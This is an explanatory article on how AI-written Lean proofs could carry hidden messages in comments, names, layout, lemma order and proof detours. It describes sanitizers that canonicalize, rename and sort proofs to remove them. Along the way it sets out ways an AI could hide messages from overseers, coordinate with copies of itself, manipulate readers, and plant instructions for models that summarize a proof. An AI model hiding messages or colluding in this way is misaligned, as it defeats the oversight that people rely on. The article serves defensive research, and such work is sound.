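# Removing hidden messages from AI-generated formal proofs by canonicalizing, renaming and re-proving them

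## What a machine-checked proof is and how it can carry a hidden message

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if no step is missing or wrong. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean is the most widely used proof assistant, and its users share a large library of formalized mathematics that later work can build on.

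AI systems now write such proofs, and some are too long for any person to read. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. One day later, the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

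That confidence concerns only the truth of the theorem, and nothing else in the 17 million lines. A true theorem usually has many valid proofs, and whoever supplies the proof chooses one of them. That choice can encode a message to a person or another machine, and the checker will still accept the proof. One family of defences removes the choice by having a trusted program, the sanitizer, rewrite the AI's proof into a standard form or replace it entirely before anyone else sees it.

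### A small theorem in two forms

For example, it is obvious that if *a* holds and *b* holds, then "*a* and *b* and *a*" holds. In Lean, the theorem is written as follows.

```lean
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line is the statement that `a ∧ b ∧ a` holds for any propositions `a` and `b`, given a proof `ha` of `a` and a proof `hb` of `b`. Lean parses `a ∧ b ∧ a` as `a ∧ (b ∧ a)`. Everything after `by` is the proof script, which an author writes using commands called tactics. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits a claim of the form "X and Y" into two claims, X and Y, and `exact ha` proves `a` using the given proof `ha`. The theorem, with its letters changed, comes from the *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official tutorial.

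Lean's built-in rule `And.intro` combines a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of "X and Y". Larger proofs cite library lemmas in the same way. A library lemma is a named theorem that somebody has already proved, so others can use it without proving it again.

Lean does not check the script directly. It first runs the commands, and they build a second object, the proof term, which spells out the whole argument with no commands left in it. This translation is elaboration. For the theorem above the proof term is, in outline:

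```lean
fun a b ha hb => And.intro ha (And.intro hb ha)
```

The word `fun` introduces a function that takes the two propositions and the two proofs and returns a proof of the claim, made by joining `ha` to the pair of `hb` and `ha`. The full term also records which two propositions each `And.intro` joins, but Lean leaves this out when it prints the term. The four names after `fun` are bound variables, which only mark places, so `fun x y u v => And.intro u (And.intro v u)` is the same proof with different names.

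Finally, the kernel, a small trusted program, reads the proof term and accepts or rejects it. This is its only function, according to Lean's reference manual, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. At worst, the tactic builds a bad term, which the kernel rejects. The same is true when an AI writes the script. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on this in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, where they use two commercial AI provers to work on the correctness of cryptographic code. They run every proof through the kernel, so nothing the provers write can compromise soundness.

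### What the check leaves open

Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, and it accepts many different proofs of the same theorem. The tutorial chapter alone contains seven scripts for the little theorem, counting differences of layout. One shortens the five commands to two, another puts those two on a single line with a semicolon between them, and another proves the right half of the claim before the left. If a sender and a receiver have numbered the seven scripts beforehand, the sender can send the number four by submitting the fourth script. The choice of script carries a little under three bits of information.

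Comments and names leave far more room for a hidden message. An author can write any text in a comment, and can call a hypothesis `ha`, `h1` or `trust_me`, without affecting whether the kernel accepts the proof.

Elaboration wipes out some of these differences. The printouts in Lean's *Tactics* show that the five-command script and the two-command script produce exactly the same term, so a message that depends on that difference does not get past elaboration. Other choices do get past it. Here is another valid term for the same theorem:

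```lean
fun a b ha hb => And.intro ha (And.intro hb (And.left (And.intro ha hb)))
```

This version replaces the final `ha` with an unnecessary detour, which combines `ha` and `hb` into a proof of "*a* and *b*" and then takes the left half, again a proof of *a*. The kernel still accepts the proof. A sender who includes the detour for "one" and omits it for "zero" encodes a bit in the proof term itself, so tidying the script does not remove it. In a proof of realistic size, the author also chooses which lemmas to cite, which intermediate results to state and in what order to prove them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with length.

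### Payloads and their receivers

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent, so that only the intended receiver knows it is there. According to Scientific American, the earliest known examples are in Herodotus, who tells of a message written on wooden tablets and covered with wax. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. In steganography, the cryptographer Christian Cachin told Quanta Magazine, "the sender has lost the game" if an adversary can detect the message.

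The payload of a proof is any information the AI puts into it that is not needed for the theorem's correctness. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both a threat spelled out in a comment and a pattern in the order of lemmas that only a machine would notice. It also covers a helpful comment that explains a hard step, because the definition does not depend on intent.

The most obvious receiver is a human reader. A message for a person has to be legible, so the likely places for it are comments, suggestive names, or the line of argument itself if somebody studies the proof to learn from it. Nobody will read all 17 million lines, but people will read parts and summaries of them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are already turning the Riemann code into shorter explanations for specialists.

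Such digests add another kind of receiver, an AI that reads the file. When a proof is too long for people to read, they ask a model to search, review or summarize it. Alpöge based his account of the parts Claude had worked out on a machine-written summary, and warned in a footnote that the account "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A model may follow instructions planted in a file it reads, a weakness known as prompt injection, so a payload could distort the summary that the human reader depends on.

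The AI that reads the proof might also be a copy of the one that wrote it, or a closely related model. A sender and receiver normally need a shared key, a secret agreed in advance. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning?* explains that without a key, each can still try to guess the option the other would choose by default, known as a focal point. Two copies of one model should be good at guessing each other's defaults, but this remains a conjecture for formal proofs.

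A payload might also be meant for a future model trained on the file. Formal proofs do serve as training material, and a slide from a June 2026 talk by Lean (2026) links compact proofs to better training data, and better training data to better AI provers. Such a payload would work through patterns repeated across many proofs, so no one would have to read any single proof for it to take effect. The support for this case is thin, because the slide is evidence only that proofs end up in training data, not that a message placed in them would survive training.

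### Christiano's genie and the older oracle

The worry about proofs in particular goes back to a thought experiment in Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). Christiano imagines a genie in a bottle that is hostile to humanity and far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers together. The genie can speak to the world only through a filter, and the bottle's owner decides what the filter does to its messages. The owner can also free or destroy the genie, which cares more about being freed than about doing harm.

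Christiano considers what the owner can safely ask the genie for, starting with problems whose solutions a machine can verify, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. The simplest filter blocks everything except a correct solution. He rejects this filter because a valid proof could still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. He then proposes a way to extract an answer that the genie did not pick, but he later added a note that this scheme does not work.

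One commenter on the post argued that the danger is correct information in which the genie has turned every remaining "degree of freedom" against the reader, since the proof checker already catches incorrect information. This seems to me the right way to frame the problem.

Christiano's genie improves on an older arrangement, the "oracle", a confined AI that takes no action and only answers questions in text. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether such confinement would hold by playing the AI himself. He talked his way out in three of five attempts, against volunteers who stood to gain $10 if they kept him in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the experiment and recommends narrowing the oracle's output. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs much longer to manipulate anyone, while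 one that can give a probability to three significant figures has more room for a secret message.

The kernel checks every formal proof in full, whereas the owner of an ordinary oracle can at best test a sample of its answers. But a proof also has far more room for a hidden message. It may run to millions of lines, while the oracle paper raises concerns about just three digits.

### Removing a message without finding it

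Steganalysis tries to detect whether a proof contains a hidden message, or payload. A sanitizer tries to remove any payload and does not need to know whether one is there.

Hidden messages can be hard to detect in a language model's output. The model picks each next word partly at random, and a sender can use an encrypted message, which looks like random noise, to make those choices. Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* describes a scheme for text, images and audio that the computer scientists who built it call perfectly secure, meaning that an outside observer has no way to discover the message. Developers also often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a special purpose, and this shifts the statistics of its output, so a small shift is not evidence of a hidden message. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that large amounts of hidden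 data fit within the normal range. Both results concern ordinary model output, but there is no obvious reason they wouldn't apply to proof scripts, which a model also writes word by word.

A sanitizer can remove a hidden message without knowing the code or the key, or even suspecting that there is a message. Suppose it takes in any of the seven scripts for the little theorem and releases only the proof term. All seven scripts produce the same term, so the number the sender encoded by choosing one of them is lost. The sanitizer does need a rule for which proofs count as interchangeable, however, and that rule may be too narrow. The version with the detour has a different term, so this sanitizer would pass it on with its bit intact.

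Sanitizing a proof also has drawbacks that detection does not. It removes helpful comments along with harmful ones, even from honest proofs. And a user who only sanitizes never learns whether the AI tried to send a hidden message, which would be useful to know.

### Two assumptions

The argument so far relies on two assumptions that are not guaranteed to hold. The first is that the checker is sound, so no false theorem can pass, and the second is that people the user trusts wrote the theorem statement.

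The section on validating proofs in Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" code and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean elaborates it. It then exports the proof term, checks it outside the sandbox with the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

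Even this procedure has failed. On 28 July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any theorem, even when comparator was used (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but an attacker could combine it with a separate bug in nanoda to defeat both checkers. Six days earlier the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator (Lean, 2026).

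The false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 instead relied on a mismatch outside the kernel. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function and the function's compiled version gave different results for an extremely large position, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof needed an extra axiom that allows the compiler to be trusted, which a user would have seen by listing the proof's axioms.

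Bugs like these let false theorems through. This problem is separate from hidden messages and more serious, and a sanitizer is not designed to prevent it.

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal claim at the top of the file, but not that the claim means what people think it means. In the Riemann case, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. When the statement is fixed in this way, the AI can vary only the proof. An AI that also chose its theorems and definitions could hide a message in those too.

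### How much of the danger anyone has observed

No researcher appears to have documented a hidden message in a formal proof, either planted as a test or found in a proof that an AI had released. A proof certainly has room for one, as anyone can confirm by hand with the theorem above, and experiments have shown that models can hide data in ordinary text. It is so far speculation that an AI would hide a message in a proof unprompted and that a receiver would then act on it.

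The people who think hardest about hostile Lean files mostly worry about false proofs rather than hidden messages. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), a formal-methods researcher and a Lean programmer bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes comparator, turns out to be flawed, and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. They note that a small exploit in a small file is easy to find, while the same exploit in a very large file is "a completely different story", and this applies to hidden messages as well.

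The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since few people seem to have looked and a well-hidden message would be hard to find. Nothing suggests that the Riemann proof contains a message, but its 17 million lines are too many for anyone to rule one out by reading them.

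## Counting the bits a proof can carry before and after cleaning

If an AI can choose among N valid proofs, and the receiver can tell all of them apart, the choice can carry a hidden message of at most log₂ N bits. This number is the capacity of the proof. For example, the capacity is one bit with two possible proofs and ten bits with 1,024.

How many proofs a receiver can tell apart depends on the receiver. A program reading the file can detect whether a line ends in one space or two, but a person looking at a printed page cannot. The cautious choice is to assume that the receiver can detect every difference in the released file, and to count them all.

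Capacity is an upper limit. A sender who wants to stay unnoticed can send fewer bits, because the count includes proofs with gibberish in their comments, which any reader would find odd. Capacity is finite only if proof length is limited, since an author can always add another comment or unnecessary step.

### An invented specimen

The defences are easier to compare on one proof with fixed numbers. The proof in the table below and its figures are invented, but real Lean proofs offer every kind of choice it contains.

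| Choice open to the AI | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comments: 1,200 characters, each one of 95 keyboard symbols | 95^1200 | 7,884 |
| Layout: 200 yes/no choices, such as whether to break a line | 2^200 | 200 |
| Local names: 64 names, each from its own list of 1,024 | 1,024^64 | 640 |
| Order of 12 independent helper lemmas | 12! | 28.8 |
| Tactics: 100 choices between two commands that yield the same proof term | 2^100 | 100 |
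| Detours: 50 places to include or omit one | 2^50 | 50 |
| Library lemmas: 30 choices between two that both do the job | 2^30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **about 8,933** |

A helper lemma is a small theorem proved on the way to the main one. The 12 in the specimen don't rely on each other, so they can appear in any of 479,001,600 orders, and the choice of order can carry log₂ of that number, or 28.8 bits. The detours are like the one in the little theorem.

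Comments make up 88% of the total. The other choices come to 1,049 bits, still enough for about 131 characters of ordinary text.

Adding the rows assumes the choices are independent, so that every combination gives a valid proof. The numbers of options then multiply, and their logarithms add. If some combinations fail, the capacity is lower than the sum. For example, if one helper lemma cites another and so must come after it, half of the 12! orders are invalid, and the order carries 27.8 bits. If each lemma cites the one before it, only one order is valid, and the order carries zero bits.

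### What a sanitizer leaves

A sanitizer can be written as a function f that takes a proof p and releases f(p). The receiver sees only the output, so two proofs with the same output convey the same message. If f is deterministic, the residual capacity is therefore log₂ of the number of distinct values f takes on the valid proofs.

Suppose first that f releases the same text for every valid proof. There is then only one possible output, which carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. No code or secret key helps the sender, because the output doesn't depend on which valid proof the AI chooses. The AI can still choose whether to supply a proof at all, which the formula does not count. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, makes this point about a filter for AI agents' outgoing messages, noting that an agent can always leak one bit by sending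 or not sending.

Suppose that f merges the proofs in pairs, so that each output could have come from either of two inputs. This halves the number of outputs, which lowers its base-2 logarithm by one. The specimen could then carry 8,932 bits instead of 8,933, even though the sanitizer had thrown away half of the possible proofs. If f merges proofs in groups of equal size, each group must contain 2^k proofs to remove k bits.

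The share of proofs that a sanitizer changes is a poor guide to how much hidden information it removes. A choice among 1,024 proofs can carry ten bits. If a sanitizer turns 513 of them into one standard text and leaves the other 511 alone, 512 different outputs remain, and a choice among those can carry nine bits. The sanitizer has handled about half of the proofs but removed only one bit. A sender who knows the rule will use the proofs that the sanitizer leaves alone.

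For sanitizers that act partly at random, counting outputs is not enough, because the receiver may be unsure which input produced the output. Metere uses a more general measure, the mutual information between the bit X that the sender embeds and the bit Y that the receiver recovers:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of x and y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, for example when the output is constant. When this measure is applied to whole messages and the sanitizer is deterministic, the most any sender can achieve is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, so the two definitions agree.

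Metere wrote fifteen working encoders for text, images and audio and measured how much of each message got through. With every defence switched on, the text encoders got nothing through, but an untested encoder might do better. Counting the outputs of f gives a limit that holds for every possible encoder.

### Why noise is weaker than merging

A sanitizer could also scramble the proof at random. Suppose it flips each of the specimen's 200 layout choices with a probability of 10%. The receiver gets about 20 wrong bits and doesn't know which. But the sender can use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can repair the errors. The simplest code repeats every bit five times, and the receiver takes the majority value. That value is wrong less than 1% of the time for each message bit, and the 200 choices still carry a 40-bit message.

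Better codes carry more. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*, state the classical result, Shannon's coding theorem. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability p, its capacity per bit sent is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

At any rate below this capacity, some codes have a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the message gets longer. When p is 10%, the capacity is 0.53 bits per choice, so long codes can send about 106 bits through 200 choices. When p is 25%, the capacity is 0.19, or about 38 bits through 200 choices. The capacity is zero only when p is 50%, because the released choice is then independent of the original.

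Kiayias and colleagues' scheme for hiding messages produces errors even when nobody interferes. The sender draws an innocent message at random and applies a secret function that turns it into a single bit. If that isn't the bit the sender wants, the sender draws a second message and sends it whatever its bit. On average this sends the wrong bit at least a quarter of the time, so the scheme uses an error-correcting code to correct the errors.

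*GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with overwriting in practice, though in the weights of AI models rather than in proofs. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and their last binary digits hardly affect how well the model works. The researchers hid malware in those digits in four models and tried seven defences. Before the defences were applied, the receiver could recover practically every bit, so a drop of 50 percentage points in recovery means that the receiver does no better than guessing.

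Their method overwrites the digits with a pattern that does not depend on the payload, and recovery fell by about 50 points whichever code the sender used. Random bit flips lowered recovery by 2.7 points, and by only 0.2 when the sender repeated each bit five times. This comparison is unfair to random flips, because they changed only about 0.33 million bits, against 9.6 million for overwriting. Adding random numbers to the weights lowered recovery by 38 to 40 points, and repetition did not help the sender, but recovery stayed above chance.

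Foundjem and colleagues also prove that overwriting leaves zero capacity if it replaces every bit of the carrier with bits that do not depend on the payload. This holds even if the overwriting pattern is public. The proof covers only the replaced bits, so a payload elsewhere in the weights survives. Similarly, deleting every comment in a proof does not affect a message encoded in the order of the lemmas.

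Metere found the same problem with images. If a scrambler changes only some of the pixels, the receiver reads each bit correctly with probability 0.5 + 0.5u, where u is the fraction of pixels left untouched. With half the pixels scrambled, the receiver still gets three in four bits right on average.

Timing works similarly. An AI could signal by how long it waits before sending, and a random delay only blurs the signal. When Metere rounded the sending times to a grid, about a fifth of the channel's capacity remained, but releasing messages at fixed intervals eliminated it.

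One result does favour noise. Li and Craver (2011) show in *A square-root law for active wardens* that when the sender has no secret key to protect the channel, the number of errors needed to break it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent object that holds the message. A cover a hundred times as long would need at most roughly ten times as many errors, so spreading the message over a longer proof makes it more fragile. Two copies of a model that have to guess each other's defaults might have no such key. But a sanitizer's user can't know whether the sender has one, and a constant output works in either case.

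### Active wardens and minimal requisite fidelity

In the standard story about steganography, Alice and Bob exchange messages while a warden looks on. A proof sanitizer is an active warden, which changes the messages in transit, rather than a passive one, which only watches and reports.

The idea comes from network security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) described a plan to route all of a network's traffic through active wardens, which would keep the open communication intact and remove anything extraneous or ambiguous. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) then built one for a network firewall, described in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. They wrote that researchers had discussed active wardens for nearly two decades without publishing one that worked on network traffic.

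Their main concept is minimal requisite fidelity, a degree of faithfulness to the original that is good enough for legitimate users but too poor for a hidden message to survive. In practice, the warden changes everything that legitimate use does not need.

How well this works depends on the carrier. No exact rules define what an image means, so the warden can add noise up to the point where people would notice. Noise would break internet traffic, which follows exact rules, but the warden can use those rules to find the parts that have no effect. For example, a packet header contains a few reserved bits that receivers ignore, and a warden can set them all to zero. Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in carriers like this with high assurance, though they do not claim this for every channel.

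A formal proof is much more like a network packet than an image. Random changes to a proof term would usually make the kernel reject it, but the language's exact rules guarantee that a sanitizer can delete a comment without making the proof invalid.

It is harder to decide what legitimate users need from a proof than from a packet. A user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs a single word. A mathematician who wants to understand the argument needs sensible names and a readable order, and the AI has some choice in both. Metere faced the same problem with the average brightness of images, which can carry a message across a series of pictures. Giving every picture the same brightness would ruin the charts, so the filter rounds each picture's average brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to three bits per picture.

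A fixed set of rules can also be a weakness. According to *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021), a warden with fixed rules does worse against adaptive senders than one that changes its rules. The senders presumably switch to whatever the rules leave alone. A proof sanitizer has less reason to rotate its rules, since it has time to apply all of them to every file. But a fixed list protects against an adaptive sender only if it leaves the sender few choices.

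### A short message can be enough

Capacity limits the length of a message but not the harm it can do. With 20 bits, a sender can pick one of about a million messages, of any length, that the two sides prepared earlier. By including or omitting a single optional detour, the sender could tell another AI whether to go ahead with a plan it already knows. The specimen's 7,884 bits of comments, by contrast, may contain only helpful explanations.

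Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure a hidden message by its usefulness instead. They compare a receiver who knows the code with a "sentinel", a trusted agent that is about as capable but does not know it. Both attempt the same task, once with the message and once without. The receiver's gain, I_rec, is its best score with the message minus its best score without it, and I_sen is the same for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference:

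gap = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can access. It is 1 if the sentinel gains nothing and 0 if the sentinel and the receiver gain equally.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained language models to keep track of a series of coin flips using code words. One model wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, and reading these notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned none of the code words and 0.29 for one that had learned two of the four, which gained 37 points. The measure therefore works as expected when the experimenters have planted the code, but detecting a planted code is easier than finding an unknown one.

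Capacity doesn't determine the gap. A watermark, a pattern that a company hides in its model's text to show where the text came from, may contain many bits, but its gap is zero on any task where knowing the origin doesn't help. A single bit can have the largest possible normalised gap if it determines the receiver's decision and the sentinel can't read it.

The gap does not detect a message that everyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications, and it learned to hint at the decision through a positive or negative tone. An ordinary model picked up the hint just as well, with both at about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A plain-English threat in a proof comment, which is what Christiano feared from his genie, would likewise have a gap of zero, but it does count toward capacity.

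The gap also depends on which task is chosen. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of test tasks, there is a payload that scores zero on all of them and still helps the receiver with something else. In their construction, the payload is one encrypted bit, which raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100% on a task outside the list. They also construct a payload that is useless until the receiver learns a further fact, so a test that omits this fact won't detect the payload.

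Finally, the tester must be able to show the same message to both agents, watch what they do without real consequences, and see the effect soon. This is feasible when the receiver is a copy of the AI that wrote the proof, but much harder when it is a human reader or a future model that will train on the file years later. Measuring capacity requires neither a receiver to test nor a guess about what the receiver wants, so capacity is the safer measure for a sanitizer that has to work against all of them. The gap is better suited to testing a specific suspicion, such as whether a cleaned proof still helps a copy of the AI that wrote it more than it helps an equally capable model from another company.

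## Stripping comments, reformatting, renaming and reordering

The sanitizers that take the least work edit the proof script without changing the theorem or the steps that prove it. They remove the AI's comments and replace its layout, names and ordering. The table shows the invented specimen through six such edits. Of the specimen's 64 names, 52 are assumed to belong to variables and hypotheses and the other 12 to the helper lemmas.

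| Step | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's file | | 8,933 |
| Delete comments and documentation strings | 7,884 | 1,049 |
| Parse the file and print it in a fixed layout | 200 | 849 |
| Allow only listed characters | 0 | 849 |
| Rename variables and hypotheses | 520 | 329 |
| Rename helper lemmas | 120 | 209 |
| Sort helper lemmas | 28.8 | 180 |

### Comments and layout

The sanitizer deletes ordinary comments, which Lean skips when it reads a file. It also deletes documentation strings, which are comments that Lean attaches to the theorem or definition below them and shows to anyone who looks that item up. It has to use Lean's own parser to find comments, because the two hyphens that open one may also occur inside quoted text.

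The parser turns the file into a syntax tree, a record of which expression belongs to which command. The sanitizer then prints the tree as text in its own layout. According to Lean's documentation, the built-in printer works through the tree from right to left. When it writes a symbol, it already has the next one, so it can check whether the two need a space between them. It also adds optional spaces and line breaks for appearance.

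Programmers usually want a formatter to respect the author's taste. Mario Carneiro, a long-standing Lean developer, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of Lean's user forum, that the hard part is preserving code that somebody has already laid out well by hand. A sanitizer doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to destroy the author's layout. It also doesn't need elegant line breaks, which Sebastian Ullrich, another Lean developer, called "an art" in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021). He thought that acceptable ones would take somebody a month of work.

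Formatters made for programmers can leave places to hide a message. *LeanFmt* (duckki) describes a formatter that keeps comments and tokens (individual words and symbols) as the author wrote them. Lean reads `->` and `→` as the same arrow, so a file that has passed through such a formatter can still carry one bit per arrow. Unneeded parentheses can also carry bits. *Formatter example* (leodemoura, 2024), posted by Lean's creator, gives a short command that goes further, partway to the proof term. It elaborates an expression before printing it, so the spelling of the arrow no longer matters.

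The tools are also immature. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro called Lean's reformatting script "95% there" and said it very rarely produced invalid or misread code, but it failed when another user ran it on its own source. In February 2026, a user still could not find an official formatter (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The formatter *lean-fmt* relies on Lean's built-in printer. According to its documentation, a new Lean release can change the formatter's output, so two users get identical files only if they use the same versions.

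Formatting errors do less harm in a sanitizer than in daily work, because the sanitizer runs the kernel again on its output and a garbled proof fails that check.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and letters that look exactly like other letters. A sender can use both to hide a message without changing how a file looks on screen.

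The best measurements come from ordinary documents. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, wanted organizations to be able to mark confidential files, so that an AI service could recognize a stolen file and refuse to process it. Their message was 144 bits long, and they hid it in English prose in four ways:

- **Spaces.** They replaced ordinary spaces with one of four other Unicode spaces that look the same, at two bits per space.
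- **Zero-width characters.** They inserted invisible characters from a set of four between the letters, again at two bits each, so 72 of them held the whole message.
- **Look-alikes.** They swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, using 18 pairs. Each eligible letter carried one bit, and 35–40% of the characters in typical English prose are eligible.
- **Word choice.** They had the language model GPT-2 write a new text, with the message deciding which of the plausible next words it used. This gave about 2.5 to 5 bits per token.

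They then cleaned 100 texts per method and counted how often the receiver could still recover the exact message.

| Cleaning step | Spaces | Zero-width | Look-alikes | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard Unicode normalization | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing invisible format characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing look-alikes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
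| Deleting everything outside basic ASCII | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Within a single file, each step either left the message intact or destroyed it. Raz and colleagues conclude that an error-correcting code would not have helped the sender, because no message was ever partly damaged. Merging has this advantage over adding noise, which can leave a damaged message that such a code could repair.

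One of their results shows the risk of relying on accidental damage to remove a message. They took texts that already carried a word-choice message and marked them by replacing ordinary spaces with non-ASCII ones. When they then deleted all non-ASCII characters, words ran together and the receiver could no longer decode the word-choice message in any file. When they applied Unicode normalization before the deletion, it restored the ordinary spaces, and the receiver decoded the word-choice message in 96% of the files.

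The message hidden in word choice survived nearly intact through every step in the table except the paraphrase. Raz and colleagues also removed punctuation and capital letters, which destroyed that message in every file. In a proof, the counterpart of word choice is the choice of lemmas and tactics, which a character filter can't change without breaking the proof.

Two of the milder steps in the table would ruin a Lean file. Restricting the file to ASCII would lose symbols such as `∧` and `∀`, which fill Lean proofs, and standard normalization would turn `ℕ`, the natural numbers, into a plain `N`. A proof sanitizer therefore needs a list of permitted characters, made up of the keyboard characters and the symbols that the trusted library uses, and should reject files containing anything else. The specimen loses no bits at this step because all its characters are on the list.

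### Renaming variables

Alpha-renaming gives bound variables standard names without changing the meaning. The sanitizer first needs a way to tell when two expressions differ only in those names. Nicolaas de Bruijn's method drops the names and replaces each use of a bound variable with the number of binders between it and its own binder.

```text
fun x y => x    becomes    fun fun 1
fun p q => p    becomes    fun fun 1
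fun x y => y    becomes    fun fun 0
```

In the first line, the final `x` becomes 1 because one binder, `y`, stands between it and its own binder. The second line gives the same result because it differs from the first only in its names. The third line gives a different result because it returns the other argument.

The small theorem's proof becomes `fun fun fun fun And.intro 1 (And.intro 0 1)`, whether the author named its variables `a b ha hb` or `x y u v`.

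People find such numbers hard to read, so the sanitizer can put names back by a fixed rule, such as `v0` for the first binder in the file, `v1` for the second and so on. Each binder needs a fresh name. Renaming `y` to `x` in `fun x y => x`, for example, would give `fun x x => x`, where the last `x` refers to the second argument instead of the first.

Renaming is harder in a proof script than in a proof term, because a script does not always show where a name comes from. For example, `have : P` creates a hypothesis called `this`, although the word does not appear in the command. The sanitizer has to elaborate the script and record which hypothesis each name refers to. Lean also lets an author pass an argument by name, as in `(n := 3)`, so when the sanitizer renames a variable in a helper lemma's statement, it must also update every call that passes that argument by name.

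### Naming and sorting helper lemmas

The obvious ways to tidy the helper lemmas don't remove a message hidden in their order. If the sanitizer sorts them alphabetically by the AI's names and then renames them `lemma1` to `lemma12`, the AI can pick names that produce any order, so all 28.8 bits of the order survive. If the sanitizer instead numbers the lemmas in the order in which they appear and then sorts them by number, their order doesn't change.

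The lemma's name and position should therefore depend only on its contents. A hash of those contents can determine both. A hash is a short value that a fixed function computes from a text, and different texts almost never share one.

1. Start with the lemmas that cite no other helper lemma. Give their variables standard names, compute a hash of the statement and proof, and use it as the lemma's new name.
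2. Put the new names into the lemmas that cite them. Then treat each lemma in the same way once all the lemmas it cites have their new names.
3. Write the lemmas out in order of their hashes, except that a lemma must come after those it cites. At each point, the next lemma is the one with the smallest hash among those whose citations have already appeared.

If two lemmas have the same hash, they are the same lemma, and the sanitizer keeps one copy.

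The variables need their standard names before hashing each lemma. Otherwise, changing `x` to `y` inside a lemma would change its hash, and the AI could use variable names to steer the order even though nobody sees those names.

*Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence*, a 2021 paper on fingerprinting expressions up to renaming, classes the plain use of de Bruijn numbers for this purpose as incorrect. The paper aims to hash every subexpression, and a variable's number depends on how deep in the expression it occurs. The same subexpression can therefore get different hashes in different places, and two different subexpressions can get the same hash. Hashing a whole lemma avoids this problem because a lemma contains the binders of all its variables.

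A sender could still manipulate the hashes. Hashes are usually written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so an AI could try variants of a lemma's proof until its name began with "dead", which takes about 65,000 attempts. This adds no capacity, because the hash depends only on content that the receiver sees anyway, but it makes part of the remaining message easy to read. The sanitizer can prevent this by replacing the hashes with plain numbers after sorting. It can also mix a random number into the hash after the AI has submitted the proof, so that the AI can't predict the order.

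Names from the trusted library have to stay unchanged because they refer to items outside the file. For example, Lean would not find the rule `And.intro` under another name. These names give the AI no extra freedom, since choosing a lemma also determines its name. The main theorem also keeps its name, which comes from the user's trusted statement.

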